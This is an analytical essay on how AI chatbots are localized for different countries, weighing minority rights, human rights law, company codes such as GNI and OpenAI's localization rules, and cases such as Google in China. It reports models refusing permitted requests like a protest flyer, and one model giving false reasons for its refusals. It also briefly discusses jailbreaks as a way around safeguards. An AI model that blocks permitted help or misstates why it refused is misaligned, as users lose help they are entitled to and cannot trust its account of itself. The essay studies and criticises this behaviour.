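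CENIA says that the model is weaker at complex reasoning but more accurate about Latin America. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) documents the gap that CENIA wants to fill. GPT-4.1-mini, tested in Spanish, correctly answered 88 percent of questions about Spain's culture but 81.5 percent of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Regional training doesn't guarantee an improvement, since PatagonIA, a regional model specializing in Chilean Spanish, did no better in the same test than medium-sized general models.

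### Minorities within minorities

Giving a community its own version of an AI can strengthen that community's existing leaders. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the same argument about group rights in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She pointed out that many cultures exist partly to regulate marriage, children and the home, and that the leaders who speak for them are mostly older men. Okin concluded that negotiations over a group's rights must fully include its women, especially young women.

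Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, had proposed a test two years earlier in *Multicultural Citizenship*. He supports "external protections", which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, and rejects "internal restrictions", which let a group limit its own members' basic liberties. Te Hiku's licence is an external protection because it restrains technology companies without restraining any Māori. It would be an internal restriction if the elders of Marenia's northern minority had the northern chatbot refuse to explain divorce law to women.

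Okin replied that much of the pressure on women is private and would pass this test. A northern chatbot that always advised daughters to give up work and care for their mothers would not take away anyone's liberty, and might match what most northerners believe. It would still push women in one direction thousands of times a day. To catch this, a developer would have to check northern women's ratings separately, and then young women's, which takes a far larger sample than three annotators or even 100 respondents.

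Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, argued in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) against interfering with a group that lives by illiberal rules, as long as its members are free to leave for a wider society that will accept them. Okin thought that members often have this freedom formally but can't use it. A girl who leaves school early, marries young and has no money can't easily walk away from everyone she knows.

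Kukathas's position is more convincing for chatbots than for communities, because a woman who dislikes the northern version can open the general one without leaving her family. That holds only if the general version remains available in her language, she knows it exists and nobody checks her phone. The argument fails if the community version hides the general one or a government blocks it.

### Frightened participants and false representatives

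Consultation is hardest where governments punish people for their opinions, because people who misstate their views to a pollster will do the same to an AI company. A list experiment protects them but yields only a total for the group, and preference training requires each person's answer. In a police state, the written reasons that made the Arabic ratings so informative would be evidence against the rater.

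An older technique, randomized response, gives some protection. Each participant secretly flips a coin before saying whether a chatbot should help with a flyer against the ruler. Those who get heads answer honestly, and those who get tails say yes whatever they think. If 20 percent of people truly favour helping, the expected share of yeses is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6

so researchers who count 60 percent can work back to 20, while no single yes incriminates anyone. The price is a larger sample, because half the answers carry no information, and participants have to trust the coin. It also does nothing for the organizers, whom the authorities could arrest just for asking.

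Organizers can distort a consultation anywhere, since they choose the questions, the options and the participants. OpenAI selected its own requests, and the Qatari team wrote its own scoring instructions. Letting participants propose the questions helps. So does publishing the data, as OpenAI, Meta and the *PLURAL* team did, because outsiders can then check, for example, whether women or the poor chose differently. These measures don't make a company's panel equivalent to an election, but a company needs much less authority to adjust a default that users can change than to impose a rule they can't.

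Governments can also speak through organizations that represent communities. In November 2012, Russia's justice ministry suspended the main association of the country's northern indigenous peoples. The association reopened in 2013 and elected a member of parliament from the ruling party as its president. In March 2022 it publicly supported the invasion of Ukraine, and indigenous activists abroad formed a committee to oppose the war. A developer that consulted the association to learn the views of Russia's indigenous peoples would have received something close to the government's view.

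A useful sign of an organization's independence is whether it has ever publicly contradicted the government and kept its leaders afterwards. Another is where its money comes from. Votee's founder told Gordon that governments are the most likely customers for sovereign models, so even a private company that builds for a language community may end up adjusting its product for the state.

### The case against copying any society

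Agarwal and colleagues left contested views in their data. Kazeev and Phan think developers should not train models to reflect such views, however well the consultation represents the population. They argue that societies often fail because of values their members share, and that a model faithful to those values would help preserve the failure. In surveys of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through connections was common. A chatbot that helped users adapt to this practice would make it harder to change.

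They write that faithfully encoding every group's prejudices "gives bias a menu" rather than abolishing it. Their most uncomfortable example is the physical punishment of children. UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In some countries, most adults believe this, and a model that represented such a country accurately would recommend hitting children.

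One proposal sets a floor that no local preference may override. A model should aim to give advice that works, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Above the floor, it should adapt freely. It can follow local conventions on language, dates and diet, and it can favor different sides of real trade-offs in different places, such as individual ambition against duty to family.

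The argument is an objection to copying a survey of behaviour, not to asking people what they want from a chatbot. Kazeev and Phan reply that people reward flattery over truth when they rate answers. OpenAI's participants give some reason for optimism, since they agreed especially often with the company's rules on honesty and admitting uncertainty.

The floor also excludes less than its defenders suggest. It forbids a model from calling homosexuality a disease, because that is false, but it doesn't obviously forbid advice to marry within one's caste, which can be given without saying anything false or breaking a law. In Marenia, where same-sex relationships are illegal, the rule of law might count against the gay user. The paper treats unjust laws as a separate problem. To protect such users, a developer would need another principle, such as equal rights, and would have to defend it openly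 as a moral commitment.

Even with that principle in place, most questions people ask a chatbot are about choices above the floor. The frail Marenian mother could live well in either place, and no benchmark can settle which her children should choose. Kazeev and Phan write that advice about relying on family in old age should follow the local culture, so their approach, too, would require a developer to find out what Marenians think, including northerners and daughters.

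## What developers can do when law and population diverge

A developer can consult Marenians carefully and still find that the law forbids what Marenians want. Suppose an anonymous survey found that 60 percent of them would let a chatbot write flyers about any public official, including the ruler. The law would still ban the flyers, and the police could arrest the company's staff in the capital. Human rights law and two sets of voluntary rules for companies narrow the developer's options but don't determine which one to choose.

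### The three tests in Article 19(3)

Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognizes peoples' right to self-determination, and Article 19 protects freedom of expression. That freedom includes seeking and receiving information, so it covers a person who only reads a chatbot's answer. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict it only if the restriction passes three tests. A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids (legality). The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals (legitimate aim). It must also be necessary for that aim, which rules out a ban where a milder measure would work (necessity).

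The UN Human Rights Committee interpreted these tests in *General Comment 34* (2011). It considers criticism of heads of state legitimate and objects to laws against insulting monarchs, flags or officials. It also considers blasphemy laws incompatible with existing norms, according to UN News' *UN human rights body criticizes restrictions on free expression* (2011). A state can still cite public morals to justify a limit, but the principles behind the limit must not come "exclusively from a single tradition" (quoted in Religion Dispatches' *United Nations Affirms the Human Right to Blaspheme*).

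*Justifying Blasphemy Laws* (Cox, 2020) challenges the UN Human Rights Committee's view that a blasphemy law is acceptable only if it is meant to prevent incitement to religious or racial hatred. The committee used to defer more to governments. In 1982 it let Finland's state broadcaster cut programmes about homosexuality, because public morals differ widely and it saw no common standard. Thirty years later it ruled against Russia, where a court had fined Irina Fedotova for displaying posters near a school, including one that read "Homosexuality is normal".

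The governments that matter most here can also reply that they never agreed to Article 19. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have done neither. Both Gulf states did ratify the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which uses similar words to protect the right to seek and receive information. But the charter adds that people must exercise this right in conformity with "the fundamental values of society", which makes censorship much easier to justify.

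### Testing Marenia's three requests

The funeral request contains nothing for the state to restrict, unless the state has banned the neighbour's faith. Even then, the state would have to show that explaining when to stand and what to bring endangers someone.

A refusal to argue for legalizing same-sex relationships would fail the first test, because Marenian law forbids the relationships, not the argument. A company that blamed the law for its refusal would be restricting more than the law does. Marenia could ban the argument too, and protecting public morals is a legitimate aim, but it would struggle to show that the ban was necessary. Fedotova won even though schoolchildren could see the posters, and an adult who reads an essay in private affects other people much less. A rule that kept such essays out of a children's chatbot would have a better chance, though even that is doubtful after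 the Russian case.

A defender of Marenia's law could fairly object that nearly all Marenians share one religious tradition, so a rule against relying on a single tradition leaves them hardly any public morals to protect. The committee has never fully answered this objection. But even if protecting those morals is a legitimate aim, the state would still have to show that it needed a ban to achieve it.

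The law against the flyer is clear, so it passes the test of legality. It fails on aim because protecting a ruler's dignity isn't on the list of permitted aims. Protecting the ruler's reputation is on the list, so a state could punish a flyer that falsely accused the ruler of theft. It could also punish one that urged a crowd to burn down the palace, but it has no similar grounds for punishing a flyer about the price of bread.

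This argument doesn't depend on the survey. Even if 90 percent of Marenians wanted to ban the flyer, the ban would fail in the same way, because the right belongs to the person who wants to write it. A developer can learn from consultation how a chatbot should talk about marriage, but on this view can't use it to justify refusing to help the dissenter.

### What companies owe

Article 19 binds states, so a company does not break a treaty by declining to write flyers about anybody. The main standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but no court enforces. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law and seek ways to honour human rights when the two conflict. If local conditions make full respect for human rights impossible, companies should respect them as far as circumstances allow and be able to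 show what they did, according to the commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*.

The BIICL, a British institute of comparative law, lists some options a company can try before it gives in: complying in another way, going to court, complying late, or what the institute calls "responsible non-compliance". The company can also leave the country.

The most concrete rules come from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. It began in 2008, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account details that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Under GNI's *Implementation Guidelines*, a member that receives an order to restrict content should ask for it in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the official responsible. The member should interpret the order and the government's jurisdiction as narrowly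 as it can. It should also challenge some orders in local courts and tell users what it has blocked, why, and on whose authority.

GNI members promise not to sign voluntary agreements that would make them limit users' expression in ways that conflict with GNI's principles. This clause fits localization especially well, although its drafters presumably had older technology in mind. Unlike a ban in the criminal code, a contract to build a chatbot that avoids criticizing the ruler is voluntary if no law requires it. A member could therefore obey Marenia's statute and still have to turn down the contract.

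Independent assessors check each member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) every two years, but GNI keeps the individual findings confidential. GNI wants the effects on human rights assessed before a company enters or leaves a country, but it doesn't decide whether the company should do so. GNI's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* concedes that even principled companies acting together may fail to improve what a government does.

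### Who gains from each response

A developer in Marenia has five main options, and it can combine some of them.

| Response | Government | Majority | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Gets the restriction and hides it | Keep the service but can't tell what is missing | Lose help and may not realize it |
| Comply and tell the user | Gets the restriction, but people can see it | Keep the service and know when the law changed an answer | Lose help but know to look elsewhere |
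| Adapt the tone but not the facts | Gets local manners without its political line | Get advice that suits them, with the facts intact | Keep the facts, perhaps in a tone they dislike |
| Offer a general model beside the national one | Gets its own version but no monopoly | Can choose | Keep an alternative for as long as they can reach it |
| Leave | Loses the technology, and a foreign company it couldn't fully control | Lose the service | Lose the service, unless they can get round a block |

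Adapting the tone helps with value export, but unlike the other options, it doesn't address the conflict with the law. A regulator who wants the flyer stopped won't accept a more polite version. Silent compliance is hard to defend even to Marenians who support the ban, because they can't judge how officials use a power they never see exercised.

### Google in China

Google tried several of these responses in turn. Until 2006, Chinese users had only its global site, which the state's filters slowed and sometimes cut off. Google told the US Congress that the site seemed to be down about 10 percent of the time. In January 2006 it launched google.cn, where it left out results that the government objected to and told users so at the bottom of the page. Google kept the uncensored site available in Chinese, and kept Gmail and its blogging service out of the country so that the police could not demand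 users' data there.

By the end of 2009, google.cn had helped Google win about 36 percent of the Chinese search market. Baidu, its main Chinese rival, came to show a notice very similar to google.cn's, so the authorities evidently tolerated a vague notice. They were less tolerant of more specific warnings. In 2012, after moving its Chinese search service to Hong Kong, Google began to warn mainland users which characters in a search were likely to break their connection. It dropped the warnings within months, after the censors interfered with them.

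The move to Hong Kong followed a cyberattack from China that partly targeted the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. Google's market share fell to about 20 percent within a year and kept falling, and in 2014 China blocked almost all its services. That left the government with domestic search companies that obeyed it. Most users lost a good search engine, and dissidents lost one that had admitted to censoring, though Google was at least no longer censoring results for the government. In 2018 the press revealed that Google was building a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. More than a thousand employees protested, and the company abandoned it.

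By complying for four years and telling users it was doing so, Google therefore gave them a better service and some honesty, but not lasting access, and the rules did not visibly loosen. Nobody can say whether Google would have done more good by staying.

### Twitter's country-by-country withholding

Before 2012, when Twitter removed a post because one country's law forbade it, the post disappeared everywhere. In January 2012, the company announced that it would withhold such posts only in the country concerned. Users there would see a grey box naming the country, and Twitter would send the orders it received to a public archive. Users could still read the post by changing the country in their settings.

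Twitter first used the tool that October, against a neo-Nazi group that German authorities had banned. Most Germans probably approved. Then other governments learned to use it. In the second half of 2014, Turkey sent 477 of the 796 removal requests Twitter received worldwide. In Pakistan, Twitter withheld posts that an official had called blasphemous, then restored them a month later because the authorities had not supplied the clarification it wanted. In India, the company withheld hundreds of accounts during the farmers' protests of 2021 and later challenged the government's orders in court. It lost in 2023, and the judge fined it 5 million rupees.

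The policy protected readers abroad and produced records that outsiders could count. It also made compliance easier for the company, since obeying a Turkish order no longer affected its service in Germany. Such rules also depend on who runs the company. In the six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, it complied in full with 808 of 971 government demands, or 83 percent, up from about half in the year before.

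### Restricting a model in one country only

The Oversight Board regards this kind of geographic blocking as a less restrictive way to obey a bad law. Developers can use it for a chatbot only if they keep the restriction out of the model's weights. A refusal learned in post-training applies everywhere the model is used, which may be how Thailand's law on insulting the king came to affect requests sent from Australia. A separate program that screens questions at run time can apply Marenian law only to users in Marenia.

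A separate program also lets the company give an honest notice, because the company can record which rule the program applied. A model trained to refuse can only give a plausible reason, which may be false.

The UAE's media rules would probably allow this design, as they don't regulate a model's internal workings. China's standard apparently wouldn't, since it tests the model's output before any filtering. Cost is another obstacle, and Ball and Hackemann warn that a company may apply the strictest government's rules to all its users rather than tune a model for each region.

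Even the best notice is less useful to a chatbot's users than it was to Twitter's, because people abroad can read a withheld post and judge whether the order was reasonable, but they can't read a flyer that a chatbot declined to write. To allow the same scrutiny, a developer would have to publish the orders it receives, along with examples of the questions they affect.

### OpenAI's rules, clause by clause

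OpenAI published its rules for localization in February 2026, on the day Semafor reported the company's Emirati project. The rules are based on the "red-line principles" already set out in its Model Spec. Three of these principles cover every deployment, and three cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages developers who build on its models, and organizations that run their own ChatGPT accounts, to follow the second three but doesn't require them to.

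| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Versions run by developers or organizations |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No mass manipulation or exclusion, no undermining of autonomy or of civic participation | Required | Required |
| Privacy in people's dealings with AI | Required | Required |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
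| Localization may not override binding rules | Required, except for legal compliance | Encouraged |
| Openness about important rules, and about what localization removes or adds | Required | Encouraged |

The first commitment would forbid a version that reported dissidents to the police, if "persecution" includes that. The second could forbid much more, since praising the ruler to millions of people would seem to be manipulation on a large scale, and refusing to help with any protest flyer would seem to erode participation in civic life. But OpenAI doesn't define these terms, and it decides what they mean. If it read them narrowly, so that only deliberate deception counted, the commitment would allow most of Marenia's demands.

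Under the fifth commitment in the February post, localization may change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". This is a good rule, with two gaps. First, the clause omits the 2025 Model Spec's exception for legal compliance, although the next clause accepts that law may force omissions. Second, omissions can themselves change the balance, as they do when every fact that embarrasses the ruler is left out.

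The other gap is that much of what people ask isn't factual. Two versions of ChatGPT could give a Marenian family the same facts about nursing and costs, but one could advise them to take in their frail mother and the other to consider a care home. The rule on facts barely covers such advice, which is where a model's values show most. Perhaps the rule shouldn't cover it, since advice is also what people most reasonably want adapted.

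The strongest promise is that ChatGPT will mark any legally required omission in each response, state the type of information removed and the reason, and mark anything added. Google's notice at the bottom of the page gave much less information. With ChatGPT's notices, a dissenter would know what kind of information to look for elsewhere, and the majority would see how often the law interfered. The government would still get its restriction but could no longer plausibly deny it, so officials will probably press hardest to weaken this promise.

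### A version built for a government

None of the promises on facts and notices would clearly bind a version like the one OpenAI was reportedly building with G42. Only the first three commitments are compulsory if the Emirati government runs it through an organization's account or G42 runs it as a developer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the same distinction, promising not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in first-party products such as ChatGPT.

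The company's justification is that anyone can always use the consumer version. That is reasonable for a civil servant in Abu Dhabi, but less so for a pupil whose school provides one chatbot, or for people in a country that later blocks the ordinary ChatGPT. The pilot OpenAI describes most openly is for students in Estonia, where it has added the local curriculum to ChatGPT Edu. Estonia is a democracy with a free press, so the risk there is small. But OpenAI sells ChatGPT Edu to institutions, and the same terms in Marenia would let the education ministry decide, without any notice, what pupils learn about the ruler.

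When it launched its programme for governments, OpenAI (2025) offered countries a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens and presented this as democratic AI that would prevent governments from using the technology to amass control. A version for a whole population is much harder to excuse as an employer's tool. OpenAI could require factual balance and notices in any version that a government offers to the public, whoever formally runs it.

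The Oversight Board's reading of the UN principles supports the same approach. Principle 19 covers harms that a company is linked to through its business relationships. The Board concludes that a developer must address the harm its model's restrictions cause in clients' products, and help those clients understand when government pressure has shaped an answer. The principle would be harder to apply where the client is the government.

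### Did the October 2026 revision change anything?

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Little seems to have changed for localization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that the red lines and the order in which instructions override one another were unchanged, so the exemption for developers and organizations appears to stand. Mowshowitz also found that the description of the most basic rules now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws", and thought this a bad change. It could be bad in a country whose laws ban criticism, depending on how OpenAI trains models to apply it.

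ChatGPT should approach questions objectively, but users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains. The model isn't supposed to guess that someone wants one. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat still gets a balanced account of a Supreme Court decision. By the same logic, ChatGPT shouldn't assume that a Marenian wants the ruler's view. But if Marenia's information ministry were the developer, its instruction to present the ruler favourably would be an explicit request, and the only obstacle would be the red line on manipulation.

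Infobae also lists a new principle about following relevant social norms, but it is hard to decide whose norms are relevant. On a narrow reading, the principle covers etiquette, such as how to behave at a funeral. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, so users can't rely on any of these rules to describe what ChatGPT does today.

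### Other developers

No other large developer seems to have published rules on what localization may change. The Oversight Board found that Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude refer to human rights, and that xAI aims to maximize users' control. It also found that all six companies it tested tell users not to break local laws, but it could not find out how any of them handles a law that violates human rights.

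Anthropic's current constitution comes closest, in its rules for businesses that build on Claude. These businesses may restrict what Claude helps with, but by default Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This is weaker than OpenAI's notice, because the user needn't learn that a law was responsible. But it is broader, since it applies to products that other companies run. The false reasons that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for refusing some flyers show that a written rule is not enough by itself.

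### Safety methods in a censor's hands

Developers also have to consider how others will use their methods. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment techniques, the methods that make a model follow intended values, work equally well for any values. Training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, so research that makes the first kind of refusal more reliable also improves the second.

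They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users who can't see or contest it. They base the first part on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to which they say virtually all states are formally committed. This overstates the agreement a little, as Saudi Arabia abstained when the UN adopted it in 1948. The second part covers companies as well as states, and Musk's changes to Grok are one of their examples.

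Their evidence that misuse has begun comes mostly from China. Regulators there reportedly had companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Those numbers are at least ten times the minimums in the later national standard. The party's newspaper has compiled a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Financial Times reporters watched a Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

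Ball and Hackemann consider two opposite objections. One is that a libertarian might want alignment research to stop, because nobody expects Microsoft to check what people type in Word, and because jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) help people under repressive governments get around restrictions, much as VPNs do. Ball and Hackemann answer that models without safeguards have contributed to suicides and would help criminals and terrorists, and that the danger grows as AI acts with less supervision.

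The other objection is that the risk is exaggerated, because governments can simply ban a model, as China has done with Western ones, and courts in democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann reply that this protection depends on states being willing and able to enforce it. They add that the US Constitution might even protect a private company that slanted its own model.

A stronger objection is that China already has these techniques, and withholding the next paper would not take them away. The argument matters more for a government like Marenia's, which has to buy what it can't build. The libertarian's point about jailbreaks is strong there, because a foreign developer that makes all its refusals equally hard to bypass also stops dissenters from getting around speech restrictions. A developer could reserve its strongest safeguards for things like biological weapons and do only what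 the law requires to enforce local speech rules. This would make few Marenians less safe, though Marenia's officials would object.

### Audits, competition and warnings

As safeguards, Ball and Hackemann want developers to open their training methods and data to independent auditors, and researchers to build tests that reveal suppressed information without the developer's help. Most existing tests cover only one country or use a left-right scale that means little in a monarchy. They also want many competing models, because they think no single model can be neutral, and better public education about slanted AI. Researchers should also write frankly about how their own methods could serve a censor.

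Outside testing looks the most useful, because it works even when developers refuse to cooperate. Dissenters and the majority would both gain from it, and a government that had asked for unannounced changes would lose. Competition helps only where the competitors operate under different rules. China has many rival chatbots, but all the public ones must satisfy the same regulator. Education has a similar limit, since the government that wants the censorship usually runs the schools.

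### What the Oversight Board asks of AI companies

After testing ten models, the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law, and disclose how they respond to such demands at every stage from training to release. It said users should get a notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, naming the country and the restriction. It also said companies should check whether their models have accidentally absorbed restrictive laws, correct any that have, and describe the risks to businesses and governments that build on the models.

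No company has to follow these recommendations, because they are addressed to the whole industry and the Board's binding decisions cover only posts on Meta's platforms. But Meta has acted on the Board's recommendations before. In 2024, it began telling users when a government request had led it to remove their posts, as the Board had recommended.

The Board wants notices to cover informal pressure too, which will be the hardest disclosure to get from companies. A company can cite a statute without offending anyone, but reporting a minister's phone call would embarrass an official whose goodwill it needs, and the minister will deny the call. GNI's practice of asking for demands in writing helps, because an official's refusal to sign an order gives the company a reason to ignore the demand.

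Accidental restrictions are the only problem on the Board's list that a developer can fix without confronting any government. No official ordered an American model to refuse to write a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. Retraining the model to write it would help exiles immediately and take nothing from the majority in any country, and the ruler would lose only a protection that no law had provided.
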